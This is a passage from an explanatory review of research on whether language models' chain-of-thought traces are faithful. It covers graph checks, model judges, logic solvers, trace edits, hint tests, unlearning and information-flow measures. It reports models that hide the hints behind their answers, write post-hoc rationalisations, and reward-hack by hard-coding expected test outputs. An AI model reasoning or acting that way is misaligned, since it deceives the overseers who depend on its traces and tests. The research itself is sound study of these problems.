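(text similarity + subject match + object match) / 3.

A sentence encoder computes the text similarity. The other two terms measure how fully the names in the triple appear in the step, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no triple scores at least 0.7, the step counts as a factual error.

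For the step "Fernando Birri directed *El Tío Disparate*", the closest triple is probably the one that names Ortega as director. Suppose the text similarity is 0.8, the film's title matches fully and Ortega's name doesn't match at all. The score is (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.6, which is too low to pass, so the program catches the error. But the name matching gives credit for partial overlaps in spelling. If Ortega's name scored 0.3 from a chance overlap, the score would be 0.7 and the false step would pass.

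The program then joins the triples into a path. Nguyen and colleagues call a trace faithful if every step matches a triple, each step starts from the entity where the previous one ended, and the path leads from the question to the correct answer. Their definition therefore combines factuality, as measured against the graph, with coherence and a correct answer, but does not cover process faithfulness.

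The table gives F1 scores in percent for the answers and for the traces, using ordinary chain-of-thought prompts with worked examples.

| Model | CWQ answers | CWQ traces | GrailQA answers | GrailQA traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
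| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

On average, traces scored 15.8 points lower than answers on CWQ and 16.4 points lower on GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. They also report that the gap grows with model size, perhaps because larger models can more often answer from memory. The GrailQA results mostly fit that pattern. But on CWQ, ChatGPT's gap (12.7 points) was slightly smaller than that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen (13.1). Vicuna's gap was by far the largest.

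Some of the gap probably comes from the check itself. The method allows only one triple per step, so a sound sentence that states two facts can fail. Two experts reviewed the paths built from 100 ChatGPT responses and found that the program rejected faithful paths more often than it accepted unfaithful ones. They agreed with 95% of its "faithful" verdicts, but it had accepted only 84% of the paths they considered faithful.

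### When the graph is missing a fact

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the graph is complete, but Freebase is incomplete. If it doesn't list the director of *El Tío Disparate*, the true step "Palito Ortega directed it" has no matching triple, and the program marks it as a factual error. The problem gets worse with longer traces. If the graph contains 90% of the relevant facts and the gaps are independent, an entirely true two-step trace passes 81% of the time, and an entirely true four-step trace passes only 66% of the time.

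Building a graph from the documents avoids Freebase's gaps but introduces others. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to extract triples from the evidence passages supplied with three multi-hop benchmarks. A program then looked for a connected path to the reference answer. It found none for 2.6% of HotpotQA's training questions and 14.2% of MuSiQue's validation questions.

Some of those questions may really lack the necessary evidence, so a model can only answer them by guessing or from memory. For others, the extraction may have missed a triple that a human reader would have found. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that noise and gaps in the graph can cause wrong labels, so they released the flagged questions with their labels instead of deleting them.

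### Model judges and the GRACE benchmark

A model judge reads the documents and the trace directly, so it needs no graph. Pham and colleagues built a benchmark called GRACE to test such judges. It is unrelated to the missing-link test of the same name described earlier. Ten models wrote about 160,000 traces for multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA and logic exam questions from ReClor and LogiQA. Pham and colleagues prompted the models to use only the supplied references and to cite them at each step.

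To find out what kinds of errors occur, Pham and colleagues asked a language model to criticise a sample of steps in its own words. The model flagged more than 30,000 of the steps. A clustering program sorted the criticisms into 138 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into eight error types.

| Error type | What goes wrong in the step |
|---|---|
| Groundedness violation | makes a claim that no reference supports |
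| Contradiction | denies something that a reference states |
| Confusion | attaches a fact to the wrong entity, such as giving Ortega Birri's birth year |
| Evidence neglect | overlooks stated information, such as claiming that the pages don't name the director |
| Reversed reasoning | swaps the direction of a logical or causal relationship |
| Wrong argument reading | mistakes what the passage is arguing |
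| Rule violation | breaks a condition stated in the passage |
| Overreaching claim | concludes too much, such as turning "almost all" into "every" |

The first four types apply to the multi-hop questions and the rest to the logic questions. In the multi-hop part of the test set, groundedness violations were the most common error, at 46.2%.

Three language models then labelled every step. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful to the references in 79.2% of cases. Traces with high agreement went into a training set of 6,915. For the test set, Pham and colleagues chose traces on which the models disagreed. Two people labelled each of these traces independently, and another person settled disagreements. The final test set has 437 traces with 2,044 steps. The annotators agreed well on whether a step was faithful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82) and somewhat less on the type of error (0.75).

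Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with an average F1 of 81.5% for separating faithful steps from unfaithful ones. F1 balances false alarms against missed errors. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5%, the open model Gemma-4-31B 77.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 45.8%. Naming the type of error was harder, and Gemini scored only 72.1%. Judges did better when the prompt listed the error types. Without the list, Gemma's score for detecting unfaithful steps fell from 77.5% to 68.8%.

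These scores come from unusually difficult traces, on which the three labelling models had disagreed, so judges would presumably do better on ordinary ones. This selection may also have put some judges at a disadvantage, because several came from the same model families as the labelling models, Gemma and Qwen.

An auditor often most wants to find the first bad step, because later steps may only repeat its mistake. In the trace that ends in 1925, the first bad step names Birri as director. Pham and colleagues label each step but don't report how often a judge finds the first error. Readers can't work out that rate from the F1 scores, because a judge might catch most of the bad steps and still regularly miss the first.

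### What judges miss

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) tests judges on whole transcripts from search models by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels. When GPT-4.1-mini judged Search-R1's HotpotQA transcripts, 83% of the transcripts it flagged contained errors, but it flagged only 56% of the flawed transcripts. On the other two benchmarks, an even higher share of its flags were correct, but it still missed almost 40% of the flawed transcripts, so a trace that this judge approves may well contain a mistake.

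Jeon and colleagues propose a checker that misses fewer flawed transcripts. It turns the question, documents and reasoning into triples and compares them by fixed rules. With a 4-billion-parameter model extracting the triples, it caught 96% of the flawed HotpotQA transcripts, but only 58% of its flags were correct. About 55% of these transcripts were flawed by the researchers' breakdown, so flagging every transcript would have caught all the flawed ones, with 55% of the flags correct. Their preferred score gives recall so much weight that flagging everything would score about 98%, compared with 94% for their checker.

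Asking a model to check its own reasoning steps may make its answers less accurate. When Kwon and colleagues had five models judge their own steps and revise any they found wrong, average answer accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Accuracy rose to 85.6% when a separately trained 8-billion-parameter verifier checked each step and gave guidance on correcting errors. The test included only questions for which the researchers' program had found a path in the passages, so the verifier's benefit on messier questions is less certain.

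### Right answers with unsupported reasons

In GRACE's test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. One question is about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. The references connect him with the club IF Brommapojkarna but do not give its location. The model wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, a fact it had learned in training, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport.

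The annotators marked that step as a groundedness violation because the prompt had restricted the model to the references. The step may still be a faithful record of the model's process. It explicitly states a fact from memory that filled a gap in the evidence, which is useful for an auditor to see.

Jeon and colleagues measured how many correct answers came from sound reasoning. Human reviewers, guided by draft labels from a language model, checked 500 Search-R1 transcripts from each of three benchmarks. Among transcripts with correct answers, the reasoning was valid and based on evidence in 80.4% on HotpotQA, 56.3% on MuSiQue and 44.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The MuSiQue figure comes from only about 56 correct answers.

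On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. One reason may be that many of its questions compare two things, such as which of two films is older, so a model that misreads a page still has a good chance of choosing correctly.

### Translating steps into logic

Formal verification replaces a judge's opinion with a proof. The simplest version for the running example treats "director" and "birth year" as functions, each with exactly one value:

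director(film) = Ortega
birthYear(Ortega) = 1941
therefore birthYear(director(film)) = 1941.

A solver can derive the last line from the first two. If the trace concluded 1925 instead, the solver would report a contradiction, so it would catch an answer that doesn't follow from the trace's steps. It would also reject Birri as director, but only because whoever wrote the translation decided that a film has one director.

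*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the documents or in common sense. In one of the paper's examples, the first step is that Charlie was born in 2005, and the second is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The second step needs the unstated premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. *VeriCoT* labels each step that fails as a contradiction, ungrounded or untranslatable.

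On ProofWriter (a set of small logic puzzles), 45.2% of traces passed, compared with 25.3% on biomedical questions from BioASQ and 15.2% on questions about tax law. A single sentence that the system can't translate is enough to fail a trace, so a failed trace isn't necessarily badly reasoned. Passing was a strong sign of a correct answer on ProofWriter, where 94.1% of the traces that passed had correct answers, compared with 75.8% of all traces. On BioASQ the difference was small, at 84.3% and 81.4%.

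As with Logic-LM, the proof is only as reliable as the translation, and here it also depends on premises that a language model supplies. Feng and colleagues used a second model to judge the premises. Depending on the dataset, it rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the source text as supported by that text.

Strict logic also has trouble with differences in wording. A solver treats "directed" and "made" as unrelated unless a premise connects them. *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2026) builds on VANESSA, a verifier that pairs a logical reasoner with an entailment model to handle such variations.

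*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) also combines a solver with an entailment judge, but adds an estimate of which facts the model relied on. The method first converts the supplied facts and each reasoning step into simple logical statements. It then uses counterfactual attribution, which estimates how a step would have changed if the facts had been different. Finally, it scores each step on groundedness (whether the full set of supplied facts supports the step), validity (whether the facts the model relied on support it), and utility (whether the step helps to reach the final answer).

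Suppose a step in a trace gives Ortega's birth year as 1941, and his page has the same year. The step is grounded. But if, according to the attribution, changing the page would not have changed what the model wrote, the page doesn't count towards validity, and the step may get a low validity score. The method can therefore detect steps that the evidence supports but didn't produce, as well as steps that harm the final decision. Pramanik and colleagues report that it outperformed several existing faithfulness tests on OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA. However, the attribution is an estimate, and errors in it can make the validity score wrong.

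### What text-based checks cannot see

Apart from that attribution step, all of these checks compare pieces of text, though the order of the text can sometimes reveal a little about the process. Jeon and colleagues' checker compares each claim only with documents retrieved before the model wrote it. If a trace gives Ortega's birth year before any retrieved page mentions it, the documents can't have been the source, even if a later search confirms the year. But the model may not have used a page even if it was already available.

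In the earlier Ortega example, the trace cites the right pages, but the model produced 1941 from memory alone. The trace would therefore pass every check described here that uses only the text. Its steps form a path in a complete graph, the pages entail each sentence, and a solver can derive the answer. Detecting that the answer came from memory requires an intervention, such as changing the director's name in the trace to see whether the answer changes.

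## How can we test whether the trace produced the answer?

Finding out whether a trace produced an answer takes an experiment in which a researcher changes something the answer might depend on, runs the model again and compares the answers. The researcher can change the text of the trace (a trace edit), add a clue to the question and check whether the trace mentions it (a hint test), or train the model to forget the content of one step of the trace (an unlearning test).

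### Changing the director's name

Suppose a model has pages on *El Tío Disparate*, Ortega and Birri, and writes: "Palito Ortega directed the film. Ortega was born in 1941. The answer is 1941." A researcher can replace Ortega's name in the first sentence with Birri's, delete everything after that sentence and let the model continue. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced this procedure.

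If the model now writes that Birri was born in 1925 and answers 1925, the name in the trace determined the answer, at least in the edited run. But this doesn't show whether the trace produced the answer in the original run. The model could have recalled 1941 before it wrote anything, and still have followed a contradictory sentence once someone inserted it.

If the answer stays at 1941, interpreting the result requires reading the new text. The model might write "Birri was born in 1925. The answer is 1941", so the answer came from somewhere other than those sentences. It might write "But the page credits Ortega, who was born in 1941", which corrects the mistake openly, and the answer may well have come through the corrected trace. Or it might continue with "Ortega was born in 1941", having recovered the name from the film page or from memory without saying so. A score that records only whether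 the answer changed would not distinguish these cases.

The researcher can reduce the ambiguity by writing both steps of the false trace, "Birri directed the film. Birri was born in 1925", and immediately asking for the answer. An answer of 1941 would show that the model can bypass the written steps. As a control, the researcher can reword the original first sentence to "The film's director was Palito Ortega". If this also changes the answer, the model may be reacting to the disturbance rather than the name. Changing the film page but not the trace instead tests the model's use of its evidence.

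### Cutting, corrupting and rewording traces

Lanham and colleagues tried four kinds of edit on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 sampled traces per question. In one, they cut the trace off after a given sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a four-sentence trace as it does after all four, the last three made no difference to the answer. In another, they inserted a mistake written by a second model, as in the Birri example.

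For each of these two edits, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original trace came before the edit. The area over that curve is 0 if the edit never changes the answer, and larger the more often it does.

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
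| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

On the algebra problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer without one more than 60% of the time. On the three science sets, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. The model could already answer most of the science questions directly, so it had little need for a trace. On LogiQA, traces often changed the answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model used its trace.

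The other two edits test whether a trace helps in ways a reader couldn't see. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, which it might use for something unrelated to the words. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise above the level without a trace. The phrasing might also carry information that readers would miss. When another model reworded the start of each trace without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same. Each result makes one kind of unfaithfulness less likely in this model, but the researchers don't claim that passing all four tests proves a trace faithful.

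On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after writing a trace than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, the trace made less difference to the answer with larger models and with easier sums. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model might rely on its trace for a question about an obscure film but not for one about a famous film.

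How the model produces the trace also affects how much the answer depends on it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models broke a question into smaller ones and answered those first. Corrupting this kind of reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary trace. Multi-hop questions are easy to divide this way because parts such as "Who directed the film?" and "When was Ortega born?" can each be answered separately.

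*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for finding the position in a trace with the greatest causal influence. The method corrupts steps at different positions and removes everything after them, so that the model can't read the correct information further down.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the trace

In a hint test, the researcher adds a cue to the question, keeps the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the cue. For the film question, the cue could be "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 1925." If the answer changes from 1941 to 1925 and the trace doesn't mention the professor, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

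Turpin and colleagues tested subtler cues in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, the prompts always had the correct multiple-choice option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their traces gave reasons for the choice without mentioning the pattern. Barez and colleagues report a largest effect of 36%, but describe it in one place as the share of answers that changed and in another as a drop in accuracy. The two can differ because an answer can change from one wrong option to another.

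Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Some were neutral, like a professor's opinion, and others suggested that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints about unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models acknowledged hints more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were not trained to reason at length.

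A hint test is useful because the researcher added one of the causes of the new answer and therefore knows what it is. But the test only covers influences that someone thought to add. It won't reveal whether the trace leaves out an association already in the model's memory, such as one between *El Tío Disparate* and 1941.

### Removing a fact from the model's weights

Editing a trace doesn't change the facts stored in the model's weights (its parameters), so a model given Birri's name may still recall Ortega's. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead changed the weights to make the model less likely to produce a particular step.

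The model answers each question both with and without a trace, and the researchers keep only the questions on which the two answers agree. They split the trace into sentences. For each sentence, they train a copy of the model for five rounds to make that sentence's content words less probable. The training changes only the part of each layer where earlier research found that models store facts, and a penalty keeps the model's output on other text close to the original. The altered model then answers the question without a trace. If forgetting any one of the sentences changes the answer, the researchers count the trace as faithful.

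In the running example, researchers would train the model to forget that Palito Ortega directed *El Tío Disparate*. If the model then no longer answers 1941, it probably used that fact to reach the year.

The answer might also change because the training damaged the model in general. To check this, Tutek and colleagues gave each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset and tested a sample of the models on a broad exam. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on OpenBookQA, the probability of the targeted sentence fell by 44% on average. About 98% of the answers to other questions stayed the same, and the exam score fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

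The next table gives the percentage of traces in which unlearning a step changed the answer, and then the percentage in which inserting a mistake did.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

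Unlearning usually changed more answers, though for Phi-3 on StrategyQA it changed fewer than half as many. Tutek and colleagues regard their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer might mean that the trace is unfaithful, that unlearning failed to remove the fact, or that the model could reach the same answer another way.

Errors in the other direction seem possible too. Training a model not to produce Ortega's name in one sentence might also weaken its recall of other facts about him, including his birth year. The answer would then change even though the model never used the fact about the director, and testing the model on 20 unrelated questions might not reveal the damage.

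The test is also poorly suited to grounded question answering. If the altered model still has the film page in its prompt, it can read Ortega's name there and answer 1941 as before, even if its original trace was faithful. And the researchers keep only questions that get the same answer with and without a trace, which excludes those where writing the trace changed the answer. The method therefore shows whether a trace matches what the model uses when it answers directly, but not whether the written words affected the answer.

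Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the same steps. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility applies here, because the steps that influenced the model's answer were mostly not the ones that readers found convincing.

### Faithfulness as a flow of information

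Each of these tests needs an intervention designed for the specific case. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for conditions that apply to any task. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In grounded question answering, P contains the documents as well as the question. If a trace is faithful, the information that determines the answer should pass from P through C to A. A shortcut carries it directly from P to A.

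They set three conditions. The trace is sufficient if it leaves little doubt about the answer:

H(A | C) is low.

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the trace reads "Ortega directed the film. Ortega was born in 1941", an observer can be nearly certain of the answer, so the entropy is close to 0. If the trace leaves 1941 and 1925 equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit.

The trace is complete if, for someone who has already read it, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer:

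I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much adding the prompt reduces the uncertainty. If the trace leaves the two years equally likely and the prompt then determines which one the model answers, the quantity is 1 bit, and some information must have reached the answer without going through the trace.

The trace is necessary if changing it would change the answer. This is the only one of the three conditions that requires an intervention to test. A post-hoc rationalisation can point clearly to the right answer and still be unnecessary.

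Jia and colleagues describe the three conditions as logically independent, and a trace can certainly be sufficient without being necessary. But sufficiency and completeness are linked by the definition of mutual information:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C).

Entropy can't be negative here, so the left side can never exceed H(A | C). If the trace fully determines the answer, it is automatically complete. Barez and colleagues mention a trigonometry problem with "the answer is 4" added to the prompt, for which the model wrote a spurious derivation that ended in 4 and didn't mention the hint. Anyone who read that trace could predict the answer, so it would pass the formal completeness condition even though it omits the actual reason. The condition detects a trace that supports one answer when the model gives another, but it can fail to detect a trace rewritten to suit the hint.

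### Measuring the flow

Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate reference model and calculating the entropy of its predictions. They use two kinds of measure for the other two conditions.

Masking blocks some of the connections through which a model draws on earlier text. If the answer tokens can't draw directly on the prompt, the model's prediction becomes p(A | C). If they can't draw on the trace, it becomes p(A | P). The researchers compare each with the normal prediction using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

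KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)).

A large KL-DE means blocking the prompt changes the prediction, which suggests a shortcut. A large KL-Nec should mean the prediction depends on the trace.

The gradient measures need no blocking. For each token t, the researchers calculate gₜ, the sensitivity of the model's error on the answer to a tiny change in that token's numerical representation. They then work out how much of the total sensitivity comes from each part of the text:

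Grad-DE = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of gₜ over the trace) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens).

A faithful trace should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec. Since these are sums, a trace might get a larger share just by being longer. The gradients also describe only tiny changes, and replacing Ortega with Birri is a large one.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two open reasoning models hinted questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen's traces as more faithful. KL-Nec wrongly rated DeepSeek's as more faithful, and the difference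 was statistically significant.

One possible reason is that the hint stayed in the prompt. A model that had worked through the hint in its trace could still read the hint after the researchers blocked the trace, so its prediction would barely change. KL-DE was weak for a different reason: when a model was almost certain of its answer, the score varied with the remaining uncertainty, and this variation had little to do with shortcuts. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradients.

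The check is limited because it compares only two models. A measure that ranked models at random would have put them in the right order half the time.

### Training that discourages shortcuts

Jia and colleagues also used the information-flow idea to change how models learn. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. All four of their changes leave the responses and scores alone and affect only the update:

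- The update mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the program calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation unchanged but stops the update from strengthening direct links between prompt and answer.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute to the changes in the weights.
- FACT adds a small, deliberately harmful disturbance to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes the prompt less reliable as a direct source.

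They tested all four changes on arithmetic problems with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each problem came with a professor's guess, and 75% of the guesses were right. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four changes led it to mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

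A trace could mention the hint only superficially, so the researchers edited the hint in the prompt and, separately, in the trace. After ordinary training, the answer responded more to the edit in the prompt. After training with CoT Gradient or either mask, it responded about equally to both edits, or more to the one in the trace. This test is closely related to the Birri edit and gives stronger evidence than the mentions alone that the trace produced the answer.

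In the coding task, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. They earned their reward by passing visible tests, so they could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. None of the changes to training stopped the cheating. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the trace after ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it appeared much more often after the other three methods.

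The mathematics experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. But after CoT Gradient, its traces mentioned the hint more often, in some form in around 90% of the cases where the model followed it. The experiment did not include the two masks because they required too much computation.

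None of these tasks involved retrieved documents. The method might carry over, since a document is part of the prompt and the training would push the model to route the document's content through the trace. But a memorised association between a film and a year may not be as easy to spot in a trace as a table of outputs or a professor's guess.

### Does an unmentioned hint make a trace unfaithful?

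Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not, on its own, an explanation of the model's behaviour. They require the trace to disclose the causes of the answer, as described earlier, and they also require every stated reason to make a causal difference. If someone could reverse a statement without affecting the answer, that statement should not be in the trace. Hint tests show traces that omit causes of the answer. Barez and colleagues add cases of silent correction. In one, a trace gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and then uses the right value, 13, without comment, so a reader who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

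Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this conclusion goes further than hint tests justify. Any short verbal account has to leave things out, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. As in earlier studies, the hint test classed most traces as unfaithful, at least 80% for every task and hint across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then ran other tests on the same traces. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for one model and hint. For Llama-3.2-3B, making the model unlearn a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the method applied.

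Their main argument uses causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a hint into a part that goes through the trace and a part that doesn't. Suppose that the professor's hint makes a model write that Birri directed the film, with no mention of the professor, and answer 1925. The researchers combine each version of the question with each trace and record the probability of 1925:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

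indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted trace) − p(plain question, original trace).

Suppose those probabilities were 0.05 for the plain question with the original trace, 0.25 with only the question changed, and 0.65 with only the trace changed. The direct effect would be 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.60, so the hint would influence the answer mostly through the false statement about Birri.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero for every model and task, though its size relative to the direct effect varied. When they put the answer in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect, which suggests that those traces were closer to rationalisations. The indirect effect was generally larger when they marked the suggested option with black squares.

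This is good evidence that a trace can help produce an answer without naming the hint. But if the hinted trace ends by stating its conclusion, the model may copy that conclusion, and the indirect effect would provide little information about the earlier steps.

A second argument is less convincing. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For Gemma with the professor's hint, this came close to 0.9 at k = 16, and they conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. But a modest rate of mention is enough to produce that figure. If each trace mentions the hint with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

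1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user normally sees one trace, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry about selecting favourable runs. They argue that random mentions would have made the chance grow similarly with k for all three hints, but it hardly rose for the other two in these models. However, the chance would also hardly rise if the mention rate for those two hints were near zero.

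They also suggest that tight length limits may explain many omissions. Anthropic's results don't fit that explanation well. The Decoder reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were longer when they left out the hint, averaging 2,064 tokens, than when they mentioned it, averaging 1,439.

It is difficult to detect whether a trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as a judge. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

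The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be useful without matching every computation. They differ on how much a trace may omit. In the Birri case, the trace would correctly show an auditor that the answer depended on the wrong director. It wouldn't show that the wrong director came from a professor's remark, which someone trying to prevent the error would need to know.

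The check on Jia and colleagues' measures used acknowledgement of a hint as its standard, so this dispute affects it too. If acknowledgement is only one part of faithfulness, the measures have been checked against only that part.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

Zaman and Srivastava found that Gemma did relatively well when they replaced its traces and relatively badly when they unlearned its steps, while the Llama models showed the reverse. The choice of test could therefore change which model a developer picks as more faithful.

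*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the tests agree by training models to do well on one and checking whether they improved on the others. The study used science and logic questions and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, a model wrote several traces, and the researchers scored them with the chosen test and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones.

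Training on a trace edit improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 set-ups. Training on the unlearning score improved results on trace edits in 24 of 30 set-ups for the science questions and 23 of 25 for the logic questions. Tests that edit the text and tests that change the weights therefore seem to measure something in common. But the improvements were small. On the science questions, training on the most effective edit, replacing the trace with filler, raised the unlearning score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was about 83% of the gain from training on that score directly.

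The trace edits agreed less well with one another. Training on one edit improved results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions, where chance would give about 36. Training a model to respond to inserted mistakes made it worse at handling paraphrases in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because paraphrase tests reward keeping the same answer, while the other edits reward changing it. A model sensitive to any edit would do well on inserted mistakes and badly on paraphrases, which is why the Birri edit needs a paraphrased version as a control.

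Sun and colleagues also examined the traces that had improved most. Those that did better on the trace-edit tests had mainly become more consistent with their answers. Of those that did better on the unlearning tests, some stated the relevant facts more explicitly and others had hardly changed. The two groups barely overlapped, so a model that improves on both kinds of test may be improving in two separate ways.

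Even if all the tests agreed, they could share a mistake, and nobody has an independent record of a language model's reasoning to check them against. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same point and treats all existing measures as proxies. Some researchers hope to get closer to such a record by comparing the trace with the model's internal activity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the work of Sun and colleagues, surveys attempts to match traces with internal features or with circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a particular computation.

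### Small open models and the frontier

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models whose weights are public. Neither Tutek and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a model larger than 8 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues trained models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and checked their measures on models with 8 and 14 billion. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with broadly similar results. One exception was that Qwen's traces made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the metadata.

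The larger systems in these studies are older. Lanham and colleagues' model dates from 2023, and newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In the 2023 results, traces had less influence in larger models, but the reasoning models of 2025 disclosed hints more often than their predecessors. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how a 2026 model would behave on a question about a film.

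OpenAI's finding about the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra concerns a current frontier model but doesn't give a rate of faithful traces in question answering. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only to judge other models' traces, and they leave larger frontier models to future work.

Some of these tests would be hard for outside researchers to run on a closed model. Unlearning and gradient measures require access to the weights. Researchers can edit traces only if the developer lets users see the full trace, change it and have the model continue from the changed version. A hint test needs only the question, the trace and the answer. Researchers can also apply Jia and colleagues' masking measures to a transcript by using an open model in place of the closed one, but they are then measuring how the open model uses the trace.

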